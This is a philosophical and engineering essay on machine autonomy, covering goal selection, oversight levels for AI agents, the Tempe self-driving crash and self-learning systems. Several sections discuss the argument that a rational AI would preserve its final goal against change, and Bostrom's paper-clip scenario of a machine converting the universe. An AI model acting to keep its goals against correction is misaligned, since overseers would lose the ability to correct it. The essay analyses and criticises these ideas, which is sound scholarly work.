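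But the paper's own example of a potentially autonomous machine, a robot that fits tyres to cars, doesn't choose its final goals. Its motivations are achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low, and of pausing when it is about to overheat. Seeing what needs doing without being told is a useful skill, but it is a form of competence, so it belongs with self-sufficiency. Only a robot that could choose or revise its motivations would be self-directed in the strongest sense.

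People don't choose their basic motivations either. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe say that motivations can be innate, and nobody decides to feel hungry. This suggests that choosing every goal from scratch is too high a standard for anybody. The robot still differs from a person because its manufacturer installed its motivations for a purpose and can replace them with a software update.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that AI systems set only sub-goals, which serve goals that people set through the design. Her example is an app that monitors a user's mental health. When the evidence is ambiguous, the app may overestimate the risk of self-harm and urge the user to get help. It picks out the warning signs, possibly including some that nobody listed for it, but its caution makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people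 to seek help. Popa concludes that the designers and programmers are responsible for a failure, and perhaps also the doctors who judged the app suitable for that patient.

This describes the app well, but Popa doesn't distinguish between two ways a goal can come from its designers. She says that the goal originates in the programming and training, and that designers set it. Programmers who write down a goal do set it. With training, the designers choose the data and the rewards, and the resulting system may pursue a goal that none of them intended. The designers hardly chose such a goal, but the machine didn't choose it either.

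Bolder claims about AI agents often depend on what counts as a goal. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes agentic AI systems as generating, prioritising and modifying their own objectives, but says that such a system "has" a goal only in an operational sense, in that it keeps adjusting itself to bring its expectations and results into line. This is compatible with Popa's view. An agent repairing a program may adopt the goal of reproducing the fault, drop it when that proves impossible, and look for recent changes to the code instead. It modifies its own objectives while the user's goal stays the same.

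### Would a rational machine keep its final goal?

Yamada proposes that strong autonomy requires a self-modification function that can rebuild a machine's goals and even its standards of evaluation. But the machine would need some standard to decide how to rebuild them. According to a well-known argument, it would use its current goal and would therefore leave that goal unchanged. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and attributes it to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others.

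The argument assumes that a rational agent has a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to every possible outcome, and that it takes the action with the highest expected value. Suppose that one available action is to replace *U* with another function *V*. From then on, the agent would do whatever scores best on *V*. If it keeps *U*, it will do whatever scores best on *U*. It has to compare these two futures now, while *U* is the only standard it has, so

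E[*U* | keep *U*] ≥ E[*U* | switch to *V*].

Suppose a program that dispatches taxis has only one goal, which is for trips to arrive on time. It predicts that 95 trips in 100 will be on time if it keeps this goal, and 70 if it switches to the goal of saving electricity. The switch would save a lot of electricity, but the program compares the two options only by how many trips are on time, so it doesn't switch.

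The argument has an exception when giving up a goal is the best way to achieve it. For example, someone reliable might offer to make every taxi punctual forever if the program dropped punctuality as a goal. Such offers are presumably rare. In nearly all other cases, an agent is more likely to reach a goal if it keeps that goal, whatever the goal is.

Bostrom describes this pattern when he calls some instrumental values convergent, meaning that they would help an agent pursue a wide range of final goals. *Instrumental succession* recounts that Omohundro had earlier written of AI "drives", by which he meant tendencies rather than felt urges. Some readers objected that words like "drive" and "want" imply desire, and Bostrom restated the idea in terms of instrumental values for a similar reason. The argument requires only that an agent have a stable way of ranking outcomes, whether or not it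 has desires.

Totschnig notes that people have drawn both fear and hope from the idea that a machine would keep its final goal. Bostrom illustrates the fear with a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make paper clips. It turns the whole universe into paper clips and never sees a reason to stop. The hope is that a machine with the goal of serving humanity would be just as persistent.

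Totschnig considers two objections to the argument and finds both inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to look after her family, so a machine might do the same. Defenders of the argument answer that human minds are a muddle of instincts and social influences and never had a single final goal. The second is that it seems unintelligent to pursue paper clips to the end of the universe. Defenders answer that a machine need not share human ideas of what is sensible.

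His own objection is that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world in two ways. First, what a goal means depends on that understanding. Totschnig borrows Steve Petersen's question of whether something counts as a paper clip if all the paper is gone, along with everyone who might have clipped it. A machine that decided it doesn't would stop well short of converting the universe. A more technical description of the goal wouldn't avoid the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If the theories turn out to be confused, the machine will face the kind of puzzle a chemist would face today if someone asked her to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to release. She could report that there isn't any, or try to work out what the person would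 have wanted if he had known better.

This part of Totschnig's case is convincing as a criticism of the phrase "well-defined goal". Even Bostrom accepts that a machine might discover that its way of thinking about values rested on a confusion. Totschnig's claim that reinterpreting a goal amounts, for all practical purposes, to choosing one is less convincing. A judge who applies an old statute to a new technology has some freedom, but she isn't writing the law. Totschnig also argues that nobody can predict how a machine will reinterpret its goal. If that's right, he can't conclude that the fear of a paper-clip machine and similar monsters is unfounded, because the new interpretation might be as bad as the old one.

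Totschnig's other claim, which he considers incontrovertible, is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He argues that such a machine would understand what goals are and would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. He adds that this holds on all four main theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution or the subjective will.

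The weak step in Totschnig's argument is the move from understanding a value to adopting it. An atheist can understand a religious commandment, and the authority believers think it has, without feeling any inclination to obey it. A machine might likewise understand that philosophers expect goals to have a justification and still pursue its goal of making paper clips. Totschnig therefore needs the further premise that recognising a value moves any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it, which philosophers have long disputed even for human beings. Engineers could instead build a machine to pursue only goals it judged valid, but then pursuing valid goals would have been its final goal from the start, and the finality argument would apply to that goal.

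The underlying disagreement is about what to model future machines on. Bostrom and others warn against imagining them as people, while Totschnig objects that these writers base their own picture on today's software, whose view of the world is narrow and fixed. In a commentary on Totschnig's article, Segerdahl (2022) suspects that projecting a human self-image onto future AI has become a norm of this discussion, and he asks whether that is a meaningful aim.

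Dennis (2020), replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, disputes the finality argument on different grounds. The argument depends on an agent that predicts the effects of its actions perfectly, and no such agent can exist, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might therefore do so by mistake. Real systems also have good reasons not to look for the best action every time. A system short of time may settle for an action that is good enough, and one facing uncertainty may prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected value. Dennis thinks such systems could sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

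She also points out that many AI systems don't maximise anything. In older AI planning, a goal is a state of affairs that the system either has or hasn't brought about, so the goal would be *enough* paper clips. That removes one source of alarm. These systems don't choose their own goals either, since researchers haven't agreed on a mechanism for adding new ones.

Dennis is right that imperfect reasoning undermines the word "never" in the finality argument, but it gives less support to the idea of a machine that governs itself. A man whose values change because of a head injury hasn't exercised his autonomy, and much the same is true of a machine that overwrites its goal through a prediction error. Deliberate changes are more interesting, but the machine would still need a reason for them, which again raises the question of where that reason comes from.

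More importantly, she argues that a machine with a fixed final goal may still be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which takes up and drops lesser goals as circumstances change. It makes paper clips until the world has enough, then makes something else. Many people would call that machine fully autonomous even though its highest goal never changes. A broad enough final goal leaves nearly every practical decision to the machine, whereas a machine that changed its final goal from making paper clips to making staples would gain almost no freedom.

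Dennis adds that values might also come from designers. Researchers have built systems in which written rules restrict or redirect the choices of the part that pursues goals. For example, the ethical governor developed by Arkin and colleagues can veto a weapon system's targeting decisions if they would violate the laws of war. If designers can impose values without making a machine less autonomous, a machine could be both fully autonomous and friendly to people. That depends on specifying the values accurately, which Dennis doesn't claim anyone knows how to do.

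### The view that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical

Hooker and Kim think much of this discussion starts from the wrong idea of autonomy. Totschnig takes Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law to mean that an agent chooses its own goal, but Hooker and Kim stress that not just anything can be a law. They imagine a child who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and defends it as his autonomous choice. They think he misunderstands autonomy, as does a student who says it is ethical to harm the innocent and calls that her choice.

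They define an autonomous action as behaviour with two explanations, one in terms of physical causes and one in terms of the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation. When a person holds her breath to stop her hiccups, the action has both, since her nervous system caused it and she also thought it might work. The reasons needn't be good, but they must be coherent, or they wouldn't explain anything.

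Ethics then follows from the universality of reason. Reasons that justify an action for one agent justify it for every agent to whom they apply. An agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient. The people who lied to the police to protect Anne Frank pass the test because lying would still avoid revealing her hiding place, even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

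Hooker and Kim derive a duty to respect other agents' autonomy in a similar way. An agent that overrides someone else's plan would have to accept that others could override its own for the same reasons. This rules out oppression but allows a robot to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't seen, because her plan was to cross only if no car was coming. On their account, unethical behaviour rests on incoherent reasons and so isn't action at all. A truly autonomous machine therefore cannot act unethically, whether or not it has feelings.

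An agent might try to pass the test by making its reasons very specific. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance instructed to use its siren for non-urgent patients, but only on particular routes and at particular times. Each instruction looks harmless because so few ambulances would follow it. Hooker and Kim reply that the test applies to the real reason, which is to transport patients faster, and that if every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would stop giving way.

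A determined egoist is harder to answer. He can agree that everyone has a reason to put themselves first and still hope that other people don't act on it, just as a chess player can agree that her opponent has a reason to attack while hoping he won't see the move. Hooker and Kim would say he is endorsing a policy for everyone, but he may deny that having a reason commits him to wanting others to act on theirs. Kantians have replies, which are as contested for machines as for people.

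Even if the argument succeeds, it offers less protection than its conclusion suggests, because concluding that a harmful machine was not truly autonomous does not prevent the harm. Hooker and Kim say that independence without autonomy is dangerous and that laws should ensure the two go together. They present their contribution as a better concept, not an engineering solution. They also say that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour and not a reason for it, so a truly autonomous machine would have to produce reasons as well. AI agents can now give reasons fluently, but a stated reason shows little unless it actually guided the action.

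Wheeler ends his chapter with the related suggestion that a machine that could reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings, and adapt its life-plan accordingly, might be safer to trust with weapons or cars than one that merely follows its design. He adds the large condition that the life-plan must show understanding of people and empathy for them. Hooker and Kim hold that coherent reasoning would make such a machine safer to trust even without empathy.

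### Machine autonomy as a metaphor

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio would like AI researchers to be far more careful with the word "autonomy". In their view, researchers use it as a metaphor for several kinds of computational behaviour. The public takes it to mean a machine out of human control and becomes alarmed. They propose describing AI research as the design of computational artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying the course of action. They hold researchers partly responsible for how they present their work, though they don't blame them for every misunderstanding. Popa places them among those who deny that AI systems are autonomous on the grounds that autonomy requires something like consciousness or intentionality.

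Their description explains freedom from steering well, and is more accurate than the language in many press releases. It says that a driverless taxi achieves a goal by a route nobody worked out in advance, without suggesting that the taxi has a will of its own or is rebelling. The charge of metaphor also has some force when applied to final goals, since no machine in the examples so far has chosen one.

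The alarming reading of freedom from restriction, however, is sometimes literally true. Nobody can call back a missile that has no radio link, whatever one believes about consciousness. A description that mentions only an artefact and its goal would leave out both this fact and whose goal it is. A programmer who hasn't specified the course of action may not have fully specified the goal either.

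## How the two senses come apart and how designers match them

Because self-sufficiency and self-directedness are separate, people can keep a capable machine from acting or let an incapable one act unsupervised. Bradshaw and colleagues draw the possibilities as a square, with self-directedness on the vertical axis and self-sufficiency on the horizontal, and label each corner with the problem designers face there.

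| Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Label | A machine in this corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Burden | A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers through every movement |
| High | Low | Under-reliance | An early Mars rover, which could do more by itself than NASA let it do |
| Low | High | Over-trust | A robot lawnmower that runs unwatched at night but can't tell a hedgehog from a tuft of grass |
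| High | High | Not well understood | A warehouse robot that plans its own routes well, while the people beside it can't tell where it will turn next |

Designers build self-sufficient machines mainly to get out of the "burden" corner, where the operator has to do much of the work. Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to move up the diagonal, raising a machine's abilities and its freedom together. In practice, one often rises after the other. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes how drone engineers first had to get their aircraft to fly stably and follow a series of waypoints. After that, the main question became what people were willing to let a drone do by itself.

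"Not well understood" is an odd label for the fourth corner, because a machine's abilities and freedom don't determine whether people understand it. A thermostat belongs in that corner for its one small job, but few people find it confusing. The label fits complex machines that share work with people. David Woods, who co-wrote the article, uses the term "strong silent automation" for capable machines that don't show people what they are doing or are about to do. A warehouse robot that projected an arrow on the floor before turning would be easier to work with, though no more capable or free.

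### What a machine can do and what it may do

The square gives each machine one position, but most machines can do some things that nobody lets them do and may do other things that they are bad at. Bradshaw and several co-authors had already given a finer account in a 2004 chapter, *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, which compares sets of actions:

- *Potential* actions are all those that anyone has defined for the people and machines involved.
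- *Possible* actions are the potential ones that somebody could plausibly carry out in the present situation.
- *Performable* actions are the possible ones that a particular machine is able to carry out.
- *Permitted* actions are those that the people in authority allow it to take.
- *Obligated* actions are those that they require it to take.
- *Available* actions are both possible and permitted.
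- *Achievable* actions are available ones that the machine can also perform.

Suppose an inspection drone is at a bridge on a calm summer morning. Looking for ice on the deck is a potential action but not a possible one. Ten actions are possible. The drone can perform seven of them and has permission for six.

| Possible action | Performable | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Take off and land at the marked pad | Yes | Yes |
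| Hold a steady distance from the steelwork | Yes | Yes |
| Steer around cables | Yes | Yes |
| Take the planned photographs | Yes | Yes |
| Return when the battery runs low | Yes | Yes |
| Decide whether a mark is a crack | No | Yes |
| Move closer to photograph a doubtful spot again | Yes | No |
| Go on to the next span without asking | Yes | No |
| Fly inside a hollow girder | No | No |
| Press a probe against the steel to measure its thickness | No | No |

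The drone has six available actions and five achievable ones. Its engineers also oblige it to return when the battery runs low. The other counts follow by subtraction:

permitted but not performable = 6 − 5 = 1 (over-trust)

performable but not permitted = 7 − 5 = 2 (under-reliance)

neither = 10 − (7 + 6 − 5) = 2

Changing one permission or one ability moves a single action from one group to another.

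| Change | Both | Over-trust | Under-reliance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineers withdraw permission to judge cracks | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Better software makes crack detection reliable | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineers permit closer photographs | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wind stops the drone from holding its distance | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two changes both remove the case of over-trust, but the first means an engineer has to look for the cracks herself. The wind is the most troubling change because it creates a second case of over-trust even though the rules stay the same. However, the totals are a poor score for the drone as a whole, because they count a missed crack in a main beam the same as a short wait for permission, and an engineer could change them by splitting one action into three.

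Because conditions change, researchers have looked for ways to change a machine's freedom while it is working, which they call *adjustable autonomy*. Johnson and colleagues use the term for a system that automatically adjusts a robot's self-directedness to suit the situation, though some definitions also cover independence and intelligence. Either the robot or a person may start the change. The 2004 chapter also covers changes to obligations, the machine's abilities, and what is possible in its surroundings.

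For the drone, a simple version would be a wind gauge that cancels its permission to fly near the steelwork in strong gusts. Letting a machine give up permissions is generally safer than letting it grant itself new ones, which would leave it hardly restricted at all. But even giving up permissions at the right time requires some measure of the machine's ability. Wind is easy to measure, but a drone that misses cracks may have no way to detect that it is missing them.

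### The Mars rovers

NASA's early Mars rovers had advanced capabilities for acting on their own, but NASA did not fully trust them and had a large team of engineers manage them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues use this as their example of under-reliance and attribute NASA's caution to the high cost of failure.

Whether the caution was a mistake depends on how reliable the rovers were. Let *p* be the chance that a rover wrecks itself during a drive without supervision, *G* the gain if the drive goes well, and *L* the value of everything the rover would otherwise have done afterwards. Letting it drive is worthwhile only if

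(1 − *p*) · *G* > *p* · *L*.

If a successful drive saves one day and a wreck would lose a thousand days of research, the rover has to succeed more than 999 times in 1,000 for the drives to be worthwhile. A machine that fails one drive in a hundred would be competent enough for a car park, but engineers would be right to restrict its autonomy on Mars, and doing so would not count as under-reliance.

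Engineers also have to estimate *p*, and they learn little about it from drives they never allow. Accidents tend to reveal over-trust, but under-reliance can last for years because its only sign is work that a machine might have done. The team on Earth can at least give the rover a little freedom, see how well it performs, and extend that freedom gradually.

Distance can also be a reason to give a machine more freedom. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct uncrewed spacecraft on distant missions without human intervention. Signals took too long to travel to Earth and back for people to deal with urgent problems or take unexpected chances to do science.

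### The crash in Tempe

The death in Tempe that Wheeler describes is a case of over-trust, although some of the decisions behind it came from too little trust. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash happened on 18 March 2018, not in 2019 as Wheeler's chapter says. Uber's test car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, at night, on a road with street lights.

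Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle, not as an unknown object as in Wheeler's summary. The software then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never to "pedestrian". Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object and often predicted she would stay still. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, as a car or a cyclist would. She was in fact walking across the road into the car's path.

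The car had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 243 feet from the point where it hit her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car at that speed needs roughly 140 feet to stop. The car didn't brake for her then because the software predicted that she would stay out of its lane.

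With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software finally predicted a collision that the car could not steer around. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. Uber had also ruled out hard braking just to make a collision less severe. When the delay ended, the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car could only brake gently. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

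Uber over-trusted its software when it let the car drive at night on a road where people sometimes crossed between crosswalks, because the software could not reliably predict what they would do. Restricting the software's emergency braking showed distrust, and it would have made more sense if somebody else had been ready to brake. But Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety, because Uber had not fully replaced what the Volvo systems could do.

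The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had done too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It rarely checked recordings of its operators, and it had cut their number from two to one per car less than five months before the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported.

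Uber therefore trusted a person, as well as a machine, with a task that she was unlikely to perform reliably. The square has no axis for human supervisors' abilities. When designers take a permission away from a machine, they often give someone else an obligation, and they have to ask whether that person can meet it.

After the crash, Uber changed both what its cars could do and what they were allowed to do. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, which improved its predictions. Uber also permitted maximum braking to lessen a collision, switched the Volvo systems back on and returned to two operators with real-time monitoring. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other emergencies,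 since the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

### How long people can leave a robot alone

Roboticists sometimes measure autonomy by *neglect tolerance*, which is how long people can leave a robot alone while it still does its job acceptably. This time varies widely between robots. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* contrasts a remote-controlled robot, which needs somebody's attention throughout a task, with a delivery robot that needs orders only at intervals.

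The measure has an obvious practical use. If a robot can work alone for *n* minutes and then needs *i* minutes of attention, one person can look after at most

(*n* + *i*) / *i*

robots. An operator whose drones each need one minute of help after nine minutes alone could look after ten of them, provided that they never needed her at the same time.

Neglect tolerance mostly measures self-sufficiency. It depends on the robot's competence at the task and, over longer periods, on its upkeep, since a drone with a flat battery needs help however well it flies. Self-directedness affects how long people actually leave the robot alone. Suppose a safety rule requires an engineer to check each drone every two minutes. The drones can still tolerate nine minutes of neglect, so seven of those minutes go unused, which is under-reliance. If the engineer leaves them alone for half an hour, she trusts them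 too much.

However, a single average can be dangerously misleading. The car in Tempe had been driving itself for about 19 minutes before the crash, and anyone timing it until the last few seconds might have concluded that it needed very little attention. A supervisor needs to know how soon she has to react after a problem appears, which in Tempe was within seconds.

### The dispute over levels of autonomy

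Many engineers prefer to describe autonomy with a scale of levels. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated underwater robots in the 1970s. In the condensed version that most people cite, at level 1 a person does everything, and at level 4 the computer suggests a single option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

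Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object that such a scale mixes the two senses of autonomy. They consider a slightly modified level 6, at which the computer can find the options, select one and carry it out, but takes each step at a person's request. The machine is fully self-sufficient, since it can do all the work on the task, but it has no self-directedness. It looks semi-autonomous only because level 6 is in the middle of the scale.

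The order of the levels is also doubtful, because a computer that only lists options may not be less autonomous than one that chooses from the list. Johnson and colleagues point out that the computer making the list may hold more power if the person choosing has no other way to know what the options are. For example, a program that shows an engineer only 3 of the drone's 400 photographs largely determines which cracks she will find.

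A third objection is that one machine does many things at once. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. The task force explains, in passages that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, that a mission consists of changing functions, many of them running at the same time, and that people and computers can share each one differently. The inspection drone might hold its position without approval, need approval to photograph a new span, and need a pilot to fly it across a road, so an average of the three levels would not describe any of these functions.

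Bradshaw and colleagues also complain, among other things, that levels give designers too little guidance and do nothing for teamwork. These objections are less persuasive, because a scale can be useful for describing machines without helping anyone build them. The stronger objections apply more to later users of the scale than to its inventors. Sheridan and Verplank's original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

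The case for keeping levels is that people need a way to compare robots and predict how others will work with them. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, argue that a robot's level, from remote control to full autonomy, influences how people and robots interact. Their framework starts with the task and considers separately whether the person or the robot does the sensing, the planning and the acting. This partly answers the objection about mixed functions, because it distinguishes a robot that senses for itself but leaves the planning to a person from one that does the reverse. The framework still ranks the combinations on a single scale from least to most autonomous, and the order in the middle is open to dispute.

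Other researchers no longer rank autonomy on a single scale. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) distinguishes six forms of autonomy. Some concern human involvement while the robot is running, and others concern what happens beforehand or how autonomous the robot appears. For medical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who sets the goals and can overrule the system. The first is close to self-sufficiency, and the last is close to self-directedness.

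Assigning an autonomy level to one function under stated conditions seems defensible, but a single level for a whole machine hides too much variation across functions and conditions. Single numbers remain popular partly because regulators can refer to them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales, then adopts a five-level scale designed for AI agents.

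### Autonomy as a design choice for AI agents

That scale comes from work that treats an agent's autonomy as a decision by its developers. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. The user, who may be a person or another AI agent, has a different role at each level:

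1. As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a *collaborator*, she shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, she gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, she responds only when the agent is stuck or wants to take an action that needs her consent.
5. As an *observer*, she can watch the agent's activity log and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

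To separate autonomy from capability, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that has the same AI model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy. A user asks it to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 she plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and completes her code. At level 3 the agent proposes a plan and asks which topics to pursue. At level 5 it produces the whole report without consulting her.

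The example shows that developers can hold a capable agent at a low level of autonomy, but not that a high level is sensible for every agent. Feng and colleagues say that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, but that level 5 would amount to over-trust on harder ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that another well-known scale, by Morris and colleagues, links higher autonomy to greater capability. The two views are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy developers can wisely give an agent, and developers choose how much to give.

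Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it still has high autonomy if it processes calculations in the background all day without supervision. In the terms of the previous section, this agent has complete freedom from steering but very little freedom from restriction, since its developers let it do only one thing. A high level on this scale is therefore a poor measure of how much damage an agent could cause.

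*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this distinction that the autonomy design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself and the tools involved. For example, approving the deletion of a database with no backup does not make the deletion any easier to reverse.

Like the recital in the EU AI Act, Feng and colleagues' definition relies on the ambiguous word "involvement". A level 4 agent may contact its user because it needs a password or because it needs her consent to a consequential action. In the first case it can't finish the task without her help, and in the second it may be able to finish but lacks permission. Consent can also provide almost no control. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will approve requests without scrutiny, and point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple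 approval is about as risky as one that can do it alone.

They propose that a third party, such as a government institute, issue *autonomy certificates* that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply only to a specific set of tools and environment, and developers would have to renew it if either changed. This would guard against the problem the drone had in the wind, when its permissions stayed the same after conditions changed, as long as somebody noticed the change.

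They suggest checking an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it succeeds, and the type of help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail to finish alone either because it can't do the work or because its developers made it wait for consent, and both kinds of agent could end up at level 4. Giving the first more freedom would be over-trust, while the second might be ready for it. To tell them apart, testers would also have to record why each agent needed the user.

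## Self-learning and why it makes machines harder to predict

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would describe an agent as it was when tested. A certificate is a sound basis for trust if the agent stays the same and the test covered the situations it will meet. Self-learning, in which an agent changes its behaviour through data or experience instead of explicit programming, can undermine both conditions.

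### Learning before release and learning in use

Many learning machines stop learning before anyone uses them. Engineers give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called *weights*, until its outputs are good enough. The engineers then freeze the weights and release the program. A crack detector built this way will give the same result for the same photograph months later.

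Other machines go on learning while they work. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes an office tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. If a conference takes over floor 34 for a week, the software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and unlearn this afterwards. It does this by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying out actions and repeating those that work well. The European Commission's term "adaptiveness" covers only learning that happens after release.

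AI agents are somewhere in between. The model inside an agent usually stays frozen until its developers release a new version, but the agent may save notes to a file and read them the next day. The notes change the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights, so anyone trying to predict the agent should treat them as learning in use.

### How learning weakens prediction

An engineer can read a hand-written program to find out what it will do. She can also read an older expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules about, say, faulty motors, and correct any wrong rule. A neural network spreads what it has learned across all its weights, so she has to test it with inputs and observe the outputs. Matthias thinks it matters even more that she can't see what the network has failed to learn. A crack detector may have learned nothing about cracks under fresh paint, and she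 can't find that gap by looking for a missing line of code.

Testing from outside reveals less than one might expect, even for a tiny machine. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, imagines a sealed box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four possible outputs. There are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of input and internal state, and each could produce any of the four outputs, which gives

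4^16 = 2^32 ≈ 4.3 billion

possible boxes. Riegler concludes that an observer would have to test about four billion models to find the right one. That exaggerates the difficulty for such a small box, because a computer can check four billion models quickly and each observation rules out many of them at once. But with eight inputs, states and outputs, the number is 8^64, or about 6 × 10^57, and no computer could go through them all.

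Researchers can now look inside networks better than they could in 2004. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, trains language models to explain the internal activity of other language models. These explanations help, but they come from a trained network, so people have to check them too.

Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem. Training shapes what a network does with its examples, but many different rules can give the same answers on those examples and different answers on other inputs. Wheeler repeats a story about a network that allegedly learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of the photographs of enemy tanks had cloudy skies and most of the others had clear skies, so the network learned to recognise clouds. This gave nearly the same answers as recognising enemy tanks during training, but the network would have classified enemy tanks as friendly under a clear sky.

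The tank story may not be true, but Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated something similar under controlled conditions. As Wheeler recounts, they took a network that could tell pictures of cars from other pictures and altered the pixels of some car pictures so slightly that people saw no difference. The network no longer classified the altered pictures as cars. Engineers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler worries that this is like flattening a lump under a carpet, only for it to pop up somewhere else.

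All of this applies to frozen machines, which do not change after testing. When a machine learns in use, its test results go out of date. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and records how hard each stretch was to cross. It drives into a hole because the ground ahead resembles ground it crossed easily. Its decision depended on pictures it took after landing, which were not available to the people who tested it on Earth.

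New learning can also damage old skills. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one algorithm to teach networks 49 Atari video games, but they had to retrain from scratch for each game. According to Wheeler, a network of this kind that learned the games one after another would eventually lose its skill at the earlier ones, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. An inspection drone that kept learning might get better at inspecting wooden bridges and worse at steel ones, and its engineers wouldn't find out unless they repeated the old tests.

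### A thousand identical learners

A very simple learner shows how experience alone can make identical machines behave differently. It chooses between option A, which gives a reward with probability 0.6, and option B, which gives one with probability 0.5, but it isn't given these probabilities. It tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far, or A if they are tied.

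| First try of A | First try of B | Share of copies | What the copy does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Takes A for ever |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Takes A for ever, because A never falls behind B's average of zero |
| Fails | Pays | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Takes B for ever |
| Pays | Pays | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Starts with A, may switch several times, then settles |

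After one unlucky result, the copies in the third row keep choosing the worse option forever. B's average can fall, but it can't reach zero after one success. A's average stays at zero because the copies never try A again, so they can't discover that A is better.

Some copies in the last row also settle on B. Each option's running average has a lowest point, and a copy settles on the option whose lowest point is higher. That option is B for roughly 23% of the copies in this row. Altogether, about 27% of the copies settle on the worse option.

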